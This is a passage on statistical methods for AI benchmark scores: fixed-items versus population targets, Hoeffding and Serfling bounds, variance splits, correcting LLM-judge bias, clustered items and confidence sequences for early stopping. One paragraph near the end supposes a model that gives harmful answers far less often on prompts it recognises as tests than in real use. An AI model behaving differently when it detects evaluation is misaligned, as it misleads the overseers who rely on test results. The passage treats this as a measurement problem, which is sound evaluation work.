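Almost every interval so far covers the fixed-items target μ̄, the average mean over exactly the items in the test. People who read "72%" in a model's documentation usually take it to mean something broader, such as how often the model can solve problems of that kind. This broader quantity is the population target, the mean over a wider collection of items from which the developer drew the tested ones at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The same scores can give a narrow interval for one and a wide interval for the other.

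### Random items have a common mean

Write μ_pop for the population target. Suppose the developer picks an item J at random from the population and takes one answer to it. Before the draw, the item's mean μ_J is itself a random quantity with expected value μ_pop, so

E[X] = E[μ_J] = μ_pop.

If items are drawn independently from the same population, their scores are independent and identically distributed, however much the items differ in difficulty. Unequal means therefore matter only when the interval is meant to cover the mean for a fixed set of items. When it is meant to cover the population mean, the differences between items are part of the random variation in each score.

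With one answer per item, the number of right answers is exactly binomial with success rate μ_pop, so the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit no longer needs a correction. Betting intervals with changing bets can fail badly on a sorted list of fixed items, but they are valid here because every score has mean μ_pop regardless of the earlier scores.

The normal interval is too wide for fixed items, because the sample variance includes the spread of the item means. An interval for μ_pop should include that spread, since a different draw of items would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the guide, illustrates this with results on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, where the usual interval around a simple average is much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

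### 500 items with 10 answers each

Hoeffding's interval has the same width for both targets when the model answers each item once, but the widths differ when the developer repeats items. Suppose a test has 500 items and the model answers each one 10 times in separate sessions.

For the fixed items, this gives 5,000 independent scores. The average of all 5,000 has expected value μ̄, because every item contributes equally, and the half-width formula gives

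t = √(3.69/10,000) = 0.019.

For the population, the 10 answers to one item aren't independent, because they share the luck of that item's draw. Nine right answers suggest that the developer drew an easy item, which makes a tenth right answer likely. The developer can instead average the 10 answers into one score per item. These 500 averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean μ_pop, so

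t = √(3.69/1,000) = 0.061.

The half-width doesn't depend on the number of answers per item. It would still be 0.061 with 10,000 answers per item, because the bound has to hold even for a population in which the model always gets some items right and always gets the others wrong. Repeated answers to such an item all get the same score. To reach a half-width of 0.019 for the population, the developer needs 5,000 different items.

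A score of 72% on this test therefore gives an interval of 70.1% to 73.9% for these 500 items and 65.9% to 78.1% for the population.

### Which claims need which target

The fixed-items interval is enough for claims about the test itself. A developer may want to know whether an update made the model worse on an internal test suite, or whether another laboratory could reproduce a published score. A company whose contract sets a pass mark on a named list of questions needs the same interval, because the list doesn't have to represent anything else.

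Claims about ability or future use need the population interval because they concern items outside the test. Examples are "the model solves 72% of problems like these", "model A is better at mathematics than model B" and "2% of users' requests lead to harmful answers". NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model reliably beats the other on the benchmark's questions, but the order could reverse on another set of similar questions.

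A comparison between two models needs a wider interval when the target is the population of questions. For separate runs on 1,000 fixed questions, the Hoeffding half-width for the difference was 0.061. If the questions are a random draw, an unusually easy set raises both models' scores, so the scores are no longer independent and the developer needs the paired half-width of 0.086.

### Splitting the variance

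Miller brought this treatment to AI evaluation in 2024. He assumes that the questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and builds his intervals to cover its mean. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of his paper, describes the goal as measuring the underlying skill apart from the "luck of the draw" in the questions.

In symbols, his split of a score into the item's mean and a random part is X = μ_J + ε. Since ε averages zero on every item, it is uncorrelated with μ_J, and the two variances add:

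Var[X] = Var[μ_J] + E[σ_J²].

The item part, Var[μ_J], measures how much the items differ. The answer part, E[σ_J²], is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. Averaging K independent answers per item divides only the answer part by K, so for n random items

Var[X̄] = (Var[μ_J] + E[σ_J²]/K)/n.

Take right-or-wrong scores, with item means spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected value of μ_J is 1/2 and that of μ_J² is 1/3, so the item part is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The answer part is the expected value of μ_J(1 − μ_J), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Together they make 1/4, and K answers per item change this to

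1/12 + 1/(6K) = 1/4 × (1 + 2/K)/3.

Two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

The table gives 95% half-widths for 500 such items. The normal columns use the true variances.

| Answers per item | Fixed items, normal | Fixed items, Hoeffding | Population, normal | Population, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
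| 1 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.061 |

The last column stays constant because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the item averages, and repeating answers reduces their variance without changing their range. An interval with guaranteed coverage can get narrower with repeats if it uses the variance. With 10 answers per item, a betting interval with bets chosen for a variance of 0.1 has a half-width of roughly 0.038. The empirical Bernstein formula still gives 0.062, because its last term is large for 500 scores.

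When a model gives its answer as a single token, the developer can often read the probability of the right token. Miller recommends using that probability as the score, which removes the answer part of the variance. The average of these scores is exactly the fixed-items target, but an interval for the population must still include the item part. Setting the temperature to zero also removes the answer part, but it can make the item part larger. For example, if the item means on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it turns every mean into 0 or 1 and triples the item part from 1/12 to 1/4.

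Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of the variance comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much from differences between questions. In NIST's announcement, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple data tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their success rates varied more across the table questions. Repeated answers would therefore narrow a population interval more for the logic questions.

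The same split explains why pairing usually helps with comparisons. If two models find the same items hard, the item parts of their scores partly cancel in the difference. Anthropic puts the correlation between frontier models' question scores at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. In Miller's example, each model has an item part of 1/12, there is no answer part, and the correlation is 0.5. The variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12, a reduction of one half. (Miller gives 1/9 and a reduction of one third, but 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 is 1/12.)

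Correcting his slip also slightly changes his example of a test with 198 questions and an answer part of 1/6 per model. The smallest true gap that a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time falls from 12.9 points with one answer per question to 6.8 points with ten.

### How much repetition is worth

Real tests often gain much less from repetition than the evenly spread example. Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance in their study of 99 programming problems with five runs each. Unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most

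1 + E[σ_J²]/Var[μ_J],

which is 3 for evenly spread means. The median across their models was 1.34, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Repetition could therefore narrow a population interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers. Most item means were near 0 or 1, so there was little randomness in the answers to average away.

Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all 99 × 5 = 495 results into a single binomial count gives an interval about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. It is too narrow for new problems because it treats five answers to one problem as if they came from five problems. With intervals suited to new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

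To decide how many answers to take, the developer can compare the cost c of a new item with the cost g of one answer. A budget pays for n items when it equals n(c + Kg), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(Var[μ_J] + E[σ_J²]/K) × (c + Kg).

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on K, one growing like K and one shrinking like 1/K. Their sum is smallest at

K = √( E[σ_J²]·c / (Var[μ_J]·g) ).

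If new items are free, one answer per item is best. Programming problems with reliable tests are expensive to write, and on this benchmark five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one answer. Using five runs when another number is best would widen the interval only slightly, by 1.3% if problems cost ten times as much as that and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

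All these figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures. Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs, because a single run per problem can't separate the two parts of the variance or give a narrow interval for the fixed set.

Prompt wording is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget among items, prompt variants and repeats. On MMLU, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the overall score. The recommended plan therefore adds items first, then new prompt wordings once the 200 available items run out. With a single prompt, the error stopped falling at that point, and the plan that also varied the prompt roughly halved it.

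For the fixed-items target, the developer already has every item and needs to know only how much the answers vary. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and estimate the average of all 4,400 results from only 1,100 of them. They run every task once, then pick 220 tasks at random for a second run. If the second run rarely disagrees with the first, the remaining runs can't change the average by much.

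Their simplest formula gives a 95% half-width of 1.0 point if none of the 220 pairs disagree and 2.7 points if 22 do. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.6 points for one run of each task. They also prove that one run per task can't achieve this improvement, because it doesn't show whether repeated runs would agree. With one run per task, any valid interval must sometimes have a width on the order of 1/√880, even when the reported average is exactly right.

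The main interval was narrower on average than one from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, using recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The guarantee relies on the random choice of runs, so it holds even if the recorded results depend on one another.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a Bayesian method that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an example with 200 items and 10 planned answers per item, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings and led to overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full run. These reductions depend on a statistical model of the scores, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a rule that uses the results to decide when to stop.

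### A random subset of an item bank

Often the population is a finite bank of items that is impractical to test in full. Suppose the bank has N items with recorded scores, and an auditor checks n of them at random, without repeats. The checked scores aren't independent, because each easy item the auditor draws leaves fewer easy items in the bank.

Hoeffding showed in his 1963 paper that this dependence does no harm. As Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate his result, for any continuous convex function f,

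E[f(sum without replacement)] ≤ E[f(sum with replacement)].

The exponential e^{hx} is convex, so the moment generating function of the sum is no larger than it would be for independent draws. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the auditor can use the bound e^{−2nt²}.

That bound ignores how much of the bank the auditor has seen. Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, sharpened it by replacing n in the exponent with

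n / (1 − (n − 1)/N).

His proof takes the draws one at a time. Given the items already drawn, the expected value of the next score is the average score of the items still in the bank, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each step. The k-th draw has weight ((N − n)/(N − k))² in the exponent, so early draws count for less when the sample takes up most of the bank. These weights add up to at most n(1 − (n − 1)/N).

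For a bank of 2,000 items, the 95% half-width falls from 4.3 points to 3.0 with a sample of 1,000, and from 3.2 points to 1.0 with a sample of 1,800. For a sample of 1,000 from a bank of a million, it stays at 4.3, so the size of the bank hardly matters until the sample is a substantial share of it.

When the auditor checks the whole bank, the average is exact, but Serfling's formula still gives a small nonzero half-width. For samples of more than half the bank, Bardenet and Maillard replace his factor with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is zero when the whole bank is checked. They also derive versions that use the known or estimated variance. *Concentration inequalities for the sum in sampling without replacement* (Ai, Kuželka and Pelekis, 2025) adds a bound that uses the scores' average distance from their mean instead of the scores' range.

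Serfling's factor reduces only the error from choosing items. If the model produces fresh random answers, those answers add their own error, which remains even when the developer tests the whole bank. Suppose the developer takes K independent answers to each sampled item, and write ρ for Serfling's factor 1 − (n − 1)/N. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the answers' contribution to the moment generating function by e^{h²n/(8K)}, and Serfling's result bounds the contribution from choosing items by e^{h²nρ/8}. Multiplying the two gives a half-width of

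t = √( (ρ + 1/K) · ln(2/α)/(2n) ).

For 500 items from a bank of 1,000, with 10 answers each, this is 0.047 for the average mean over the bank. That lies between the 0.019 for the 500 tested items alone and the 0.061 for an unlimited population. (When ρ + 1/K is above 1, the plain formula with n scores is shorter and still valid.)

With 1,000 answers from this bank, testing every item once gives a Hoeffding half-width of 0.043, while testing half the items twice gives 0.061. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that repeats can be worthwhile when the target isn't a plain average of scores. Its target has an extra noise term that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats, so the best plan balances the number of items against the number of repeats.

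### What no sample size repairs

All these intervals account only for random error. If a fault pushes every run in the same direction, taking more samples just narrows the interval around the wrong number.

A grader's mistakes are the easiest fault to calculate. Many developers use a language model to mark answers. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is truly right half the time. The expected score is

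0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525.

The Hoeffding half-width shrinks to 2.5 points at about 3,000 items, so an interval centred on 52.5% only just reaches the true 50%. With 100,000 items, the interval would almost always miss the true value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the grader's score is too high when the true accuracy is below a certain level and too low when it is above. For this grader, that level is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 66.7%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 86.5%.

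If the developer knows both acceptance rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true accuracy:

(0.525 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.5.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the rates from answers that people have also marked, which adds error. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by people, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points for the corrected score, however many answers the grader marks.

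The two acceptance rates can also differ between the models under test. The gap between the two rates is 0.85 for the grader above. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that on a set of biology questions, one grader had a gap of 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Correcting both models' scores with rates measured on only one of them can give a worse comparison than the raw scores. In one of Fiedler's two case studies, this correction gave a confidently negative difference between the models when the true difference was positive.

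Leaking test items raises their means. If a fifth of the items were in the training data, and the model gets them right 95% of the time instead of 60%, the average mean rises by 7 points. The fixed-items interval is still correct, since the model would get the same high score again on those items, but the score overstates the model's performance on new items. One defence is to keep the items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST programme announced in July 2026 tests models on data that their developers can't access.

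Few benchmarks are random samples from an identifiable population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from a programming website, and they acknowledge that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. The mix of items can matter more than the sampling error. The developer's mix has three kinds of question, with mean scores of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.2, and averages 71.5%. If real users ask the hardest kind half the time and the easiest kind a fifth of the time, the model's success rate is 47.8%.

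A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts that look like a test and 2% of prompts from ordinary users. A run of 100,000 recognisable test prompts would give an interval from 0 to about 0.5%, far below the 2% rate in use. To learn the rate in use, the developer has to sample real conversations or write test prompts that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

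## What if the measurements are dependent or testing stops early?

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence at one step, where it replaces the expected value of a product with a product of expected values:

E[Π e^{h(X_i − μ_i)}] = Π E[e^{h(X_i − μ_i)}].

Markov's inequality, used before this step, holds for any scores, and Hoeffding's lemma, used after it, applies to one score at a time. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the left side can be much larger than the right, and the bound can fail badly.

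The extreme case is a test of n questions in which a single fair coin flip decides whether the model gets every question right or every question wrong. Each score has mean 0.5, but the sample average is always 0 or 1, so it is always off by 0.5. For 1,000 questions, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the chance of such an error to 2e^{−500} if the scores were independent, but the true chance is 1. With h = 0.01, the left side of the equation above is 74 and the right side is 1.01.

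Adding questions doesn't help, because the whole run contains only one random event. The developer would have to repeat the run and count each repetition as a single score, so a half-width of 0.05 would take 738 complete runs.

Weak dependence can do a lot of damage on a long test. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and every score has variance σ², then

Var[X̄] = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

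If 1,000 scores of 0 or 1 have mean 0.5 and each pair has correlation 0.01, the standard deviation of their average is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if they were independent. With a million scores it is still 5.0.

### Items in groups

Reading tests usually ask several questions about each text. If the model answers them all in one session, a single misreading can make several answers wrong. Separate sessions remove that dependence, and the ordinary interval for the fixed items is then valid. But if the developer wants an interval for a wider population of texts, the answers about one text are still dependent, just as repeated answers to one item are.

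Suppose that different texts are independent of each other, while the scores within a text can depend on each other in any way. The total score on a text with m_g questions lies between 0 and m_g, so the general form of Hoeffding's inequality applies to the totals, with the squared ranges m_g²:

t = (1/n) · √( (ln(2/α)/2) · Σm_g² ).

If all G groups have the same size n/G, this becomes √(ln(2/α)/(2G)), which is the usual formula with groups in place of items.

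The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 texts. Treating the questions as independent gives a 95% half-width of 0.014. Treating only the texts as independent gives 0.056 if each text has the same number of questions, and more if the numbers differ. If half the texts had 8 questions each and the other half 25, the half-width would be about 0.063.

This calculation allows for the worst case, in which the model gets all the questions on a text right or all of them wrong. Clustered standard errors instead estimate the dependence from the data. For each text, add up the distances of its scores from the overall average, square the total, and then add the squares over all the texts:

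SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (X_i − X̄) )².

Suppose the overall average is 0.75 and the model gets all 16 questions on one text right. The text contributes (16 × 0.25)² = 16 to the sum, but the same answers treated separately would contribute only 16 × 0.25² = 1. If right and wrong answers are mixed within each text, their distances from the average mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

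In 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on Anthropic's models of the time. The table lists his ratios beside the half-widths that Hoeffding's inequality gives if the groups are of equal size. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Half-width from questions | Half-width from groups | Miller's ratio |
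|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.027 | 0.086 | 1.88 |

For groups of equal size, these ratios and the variance formula above give within-group correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. Newer models may give other values. Miller concluded that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

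Clustered standard errors need many groups to work well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with five questions per text and between 2 and 60 texts, varying how strongly the success rate depended on the text. In small tests, both the clustered and the ordinary normal intervals contained the true value too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the groups reached its stated coverage at every size. That model had the same form as the one that generated the data, so the comparison favoured it.

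Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for right-or-wrong questions in groups. Hoeffding's inequality for group totals is such a method, but it also needs many groups. When the questions are grouped by text, its 95% interval has a half-width of 0.30 with 20 texts and 0.18 with 60. If the texts are random draws and have equally many questions, the developer can also treat each text's average as one partial-credit score and use the empirical Bernstein or betting interval.

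### Scores that depend on earlier scores

Some tests have no independent groups. An agent may keep notes from one task to the next, or a tester may choose each question based on the previous answers. Hoeffding noted in 1963 that his argument also covers such cases, and Kazuoki Azuma published a version in 1967, so the result is called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

Write M_i for the conditional mean of score i, which is its expected value given all the earlier results, and M̄ for the average of the n conditional means. For scores between 0 and 1,

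Pr[X̄ ≥ M̄ + t] ≤ e^{−2nt²},

and the same limit holds for lower deviations. The proof follows the quantity

W_k = exp( h·Σ_{i≤k}(X_i − M_i) − kh²/8 )

from one item to the next, starting at W_0 = 1. Once the first k − 1 results are in, W_{k−1} and M_k are known numbers, and the only random part left is X_k, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean M_k. Hoeffding's lemma then says that multiplying by the new factor can't raise the expected value:

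E[W_k | first k − 1 results] ≤ W_{k−1}.

Applying this n times gives E[W_n] ≤ 1, so the expected exponential of h times the total deviation is at most e^{nh²/8}, the same bound as for independent scores. Markov's inequality with h = 4t then completes the proof.

Textbooks often state the inequality for steps that lie between −c and c. For test scores, that version with c = 1 gives the bound e^{−nt²/2} and a half-width twice that of the sharper form. The sharper form uses the fact that X_i − M_i lies between −M_i and 1 − M_i, an interval of length 1 whose endpoints are known before the model answers.

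The interval now covers M̄, the average of the scores' conditional means, which can differ from the long-run average. In the coin-flip test, the first score has a conditional mean of 0.5, and the rest have a conditional mean of 1 if the first answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. With 1,000 questions, M̄ is therefore either 0.9995 or 0.0005. The sample average is always within 0.0005 of M̄, so the inequality holds, but it gives no information about the long-run average of 0.5. Similarly, for an agent that keeps notes, the interval covers the agent's expected performance in the situations it reached on this run. An early mistake that spoils its notes lowers M̄ as well as the score. Only repeated runs from a fresh start can show the agent's long-run average.

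Exact binomial limits can miss the average of the conditional means in a single run more often than their stated error rate, although Bancal and Sekatski suggest that theirs cover it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of success on each of 1,000 items, but the chance drops to zero for the rest of the run if its first success comes within 49 items or its second within 350. The chance drops to zero in 8.3% of runs, and in all of those the one-sided 95% lower limit is above the average of the conditional means. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality avoids this problem at a fixed n because its half-width doesn't depend on the score.

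### Stopping when the score looks good

A tester who stops at a favourable moment has the same effect as a model that gives up. Suppose a program guesses at random on true/false questions, and the tester stops as soon as more than half the answers so far are right. There is a 92% chance that the tester stops within 100 questions and reports a score above 50%, although the program's true accuracy is 50%.

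A fixed-n interval has at most an α chance of missing the true average at one sample size, chosen before the test. If the tester recomputes the interval as results arrive, each new interval is another chance to miss. Stopping when the lower end rises above a pass mark also selects for misses, because if the model's true average is below the mark, the lower end can be above it only when the interval is wrong.

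If the 95% normal interval is computed at ten equally spaced points during sampling, it misses the mean at least once in about 19% of runs. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times. Standard methods for ranking models at the 5% level produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

Hoeffding's interval is wide enough to allow for some extra looks. On a long test whose items all have mean 0.5, it misses the true mean at one or more of ten looks in only about 3% of runs. However, the fixed-n guarantee doesn't cover repeated looks, and the slack shrinks with each further look.

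A tester can safely stop once the Hoeffding interval is narrow enough, because its half-width depends only on n, so the stopping point could have been calculated in advance. The width of the normal interval also depends on the scores and is zero when every answer so far is correct, so a tester using it might stop after a lucky start and report 100%.

### Planned looks

The simplest method is to choose the number and timing of looks in advance and split α equally between them. For ten looks at 95% confidence overall, each interval gets a failure probability of 0.5%. This raises the logarithm in the half-width formula from ln 40 = 3.69 to ln 400 = 5.99, which makes the half-width 1.27 times as large. With a look after every 100 questions, the half-width is 0.173 at the first look and 0.055 at the tenth. The tester can stop at any look, for any reason, without losing the 95% guarantee.

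Splitting α ignores the overlap between looks, since the data at the sixth look include all the data from the fifth. Stuart Pocock's method, from clinical trials, accounts for this overlap. For ten equally spaced looks, it uses a normal multiplier of 2.56, compared with 2.81 for an even split of α and 1.96 for a single look.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 vision-language models with results on 31 benchmarks. Stopping when the 95% interval reached a half-width of 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The intervals assume independent observations and an approximately normal sample average, so the error rate is approximate.

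### Intervals for every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain their targets at once with probability at least 1 − α, so a tester can look after every score and stop at any time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues give several constructions in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018).

One way to allow stopping at any time is to divide α among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives the interval at sample size n a failure probability of 6α/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to α over all n, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are enough to guarantee that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The half-width at 1,000 scores is then 0.095, which is 2.2 times what it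 would be if the interval were computed only once.

The quantity W_k from the Azuma–Hoeffding proof does much better. Its expected value never rises, so even a tester who stops the moment it reaches 1/α has an expected value of at most 1 at the stopping point. By Markov's inequality, the chance that W_k ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. This is Ville's inequality, the same rule that lets a gambler in a betting interval reject a candidate mean partway through a test. Taking logarithms, and using half of α on each side, gives an interval that holds for every k at once:

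|X̄_k − M̄_k| < L/(hk) + h/8, with L = ln(2/α),

where X̄_k and M̄_k are the averages over the first k items. The developer has to choose h in advance. If they expect to test about n items, h = √(8L/n) makes the half-width

√(L/(8n)) · (1 + n/k).

At k = n this is Hoeffding's half-width, √(L/(2n)). Repeated checking doesn't widen the interval there, because the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough to cover it. At half the planned length, the interval is 6% wider than Hoeffding's interval for a test planned to stop there. But the half-width never falls below √(L/(8n)), however long the test continues.

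Averaging W_k over many values of h removes that floor, since the average still has an expected value that never rises. With normally distributed weights on h, Howard and colleagues get the half-width

(1/k) · √( (v + ρ) · ln((v + ρ)/(α²ρ)) ), with v = k/4 for scores between 0 and 1.

The constant ρ determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to one that is valid only for a single look at the data. At 95% confidence, setting ρ = n/33 makes that sample size about n.

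The next table gives the 95% half-widths of all these methods, with the single-h and averaged intervals tuned for 1,000 scores.

| Scores so far | One look only | Ten planned looks | Single h | Average over h | Splitting α over every n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.173 | 0.236 | 0.191 | 0.259 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
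| 10,000 | 0.014 | – | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.034 |

Ten planned looks are better only early in the test. A developer who knows roughly how long the test will run should use a single h, and one who doesn't should average over h. Howard and colleagues report that the averaged interval grows from 3.0 to 3.6 standard deviations when the test runs to 100 times the length it was tuned for.

### Which confidence sequences allow unequal means

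All the intervals in the table allow the mean to change from item to item. At each k, they cover the average of the first k conditional means, which equals the average of the first k item means when the scores are independent. Howard and colleagues state that their approach requires neither independence nor a common mean.

The same is true of their empirical Bernstein sequence, which is narrower when scores vary little. For 1,000 essays with a standard deviation of 0.10, its 95% half-width is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.8 for the averaged interval in the table and 2.0 for the fixed-n empirical Bernstein interval. The sequence measures variance by comparing each score with a prediction made before that item is scored. The prediction can be any number between 0 and 1, such as the average so far or an earlier model's result on the same item, and a bad prediction only widens the interval.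 Good predictions remove most of the width that unequal means would otherwise add. With 10,000 right-or-wrong items, half with mean 0.9 and half with mean 0.1, predicting 0.5 throughout gives a half-width of about 2.3 points, while predicting each item's own mean gives 1.4.

*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives another confidence sequence that follows a changing mean. In the paper's experiments, this sequence was narrower than the one from Howard and colleagues, except at extremely large sample sizes. It was also narrower than the closed-form sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas once there were roughly 500 to 1,000 observations. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's closed-form sequence, like their betting intervals with changing bets, requires every score to have the same mean given the past.

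*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the normal interval to continuous monitoring. Its intervals can also follow a changing mean, but their coverage is only approximate.

A confidence sequence that allows unequal means can still mislead a tester who stops early on a fixed list of questions. If the easy questions come first and the tester stops after 300 of 1,000, the interval covers the average mean of those 300, not of the whole test. If the tester instead draws questions at random with repeats, as for betting intervals with changing bets, the interval covers the average mean of the whole test.

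In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) let each question have its own success probability and use earlier models' results to predict which question will be most informative to ask next. Their interval corrects for the uneven selection and stays valid even if the predictions are poor. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better than the adaptive rules.

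Khosravi and Huo go through the list once in random order. If all N scores average m and the first k − 1 add up to S, the remaining scores must average (Nm − S)/(N − k + 1). Their method applies this to the differences between models' scores, comparing each new difference with the updated average rather than with m. The guarantee holds for any dependence between the models, provided they all share the same random order.

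This method treats each model's score on each item as a fixed number that is unknown until the model is tested on that item. It therefore targets the score from a complete run, not the average mean μ̄.
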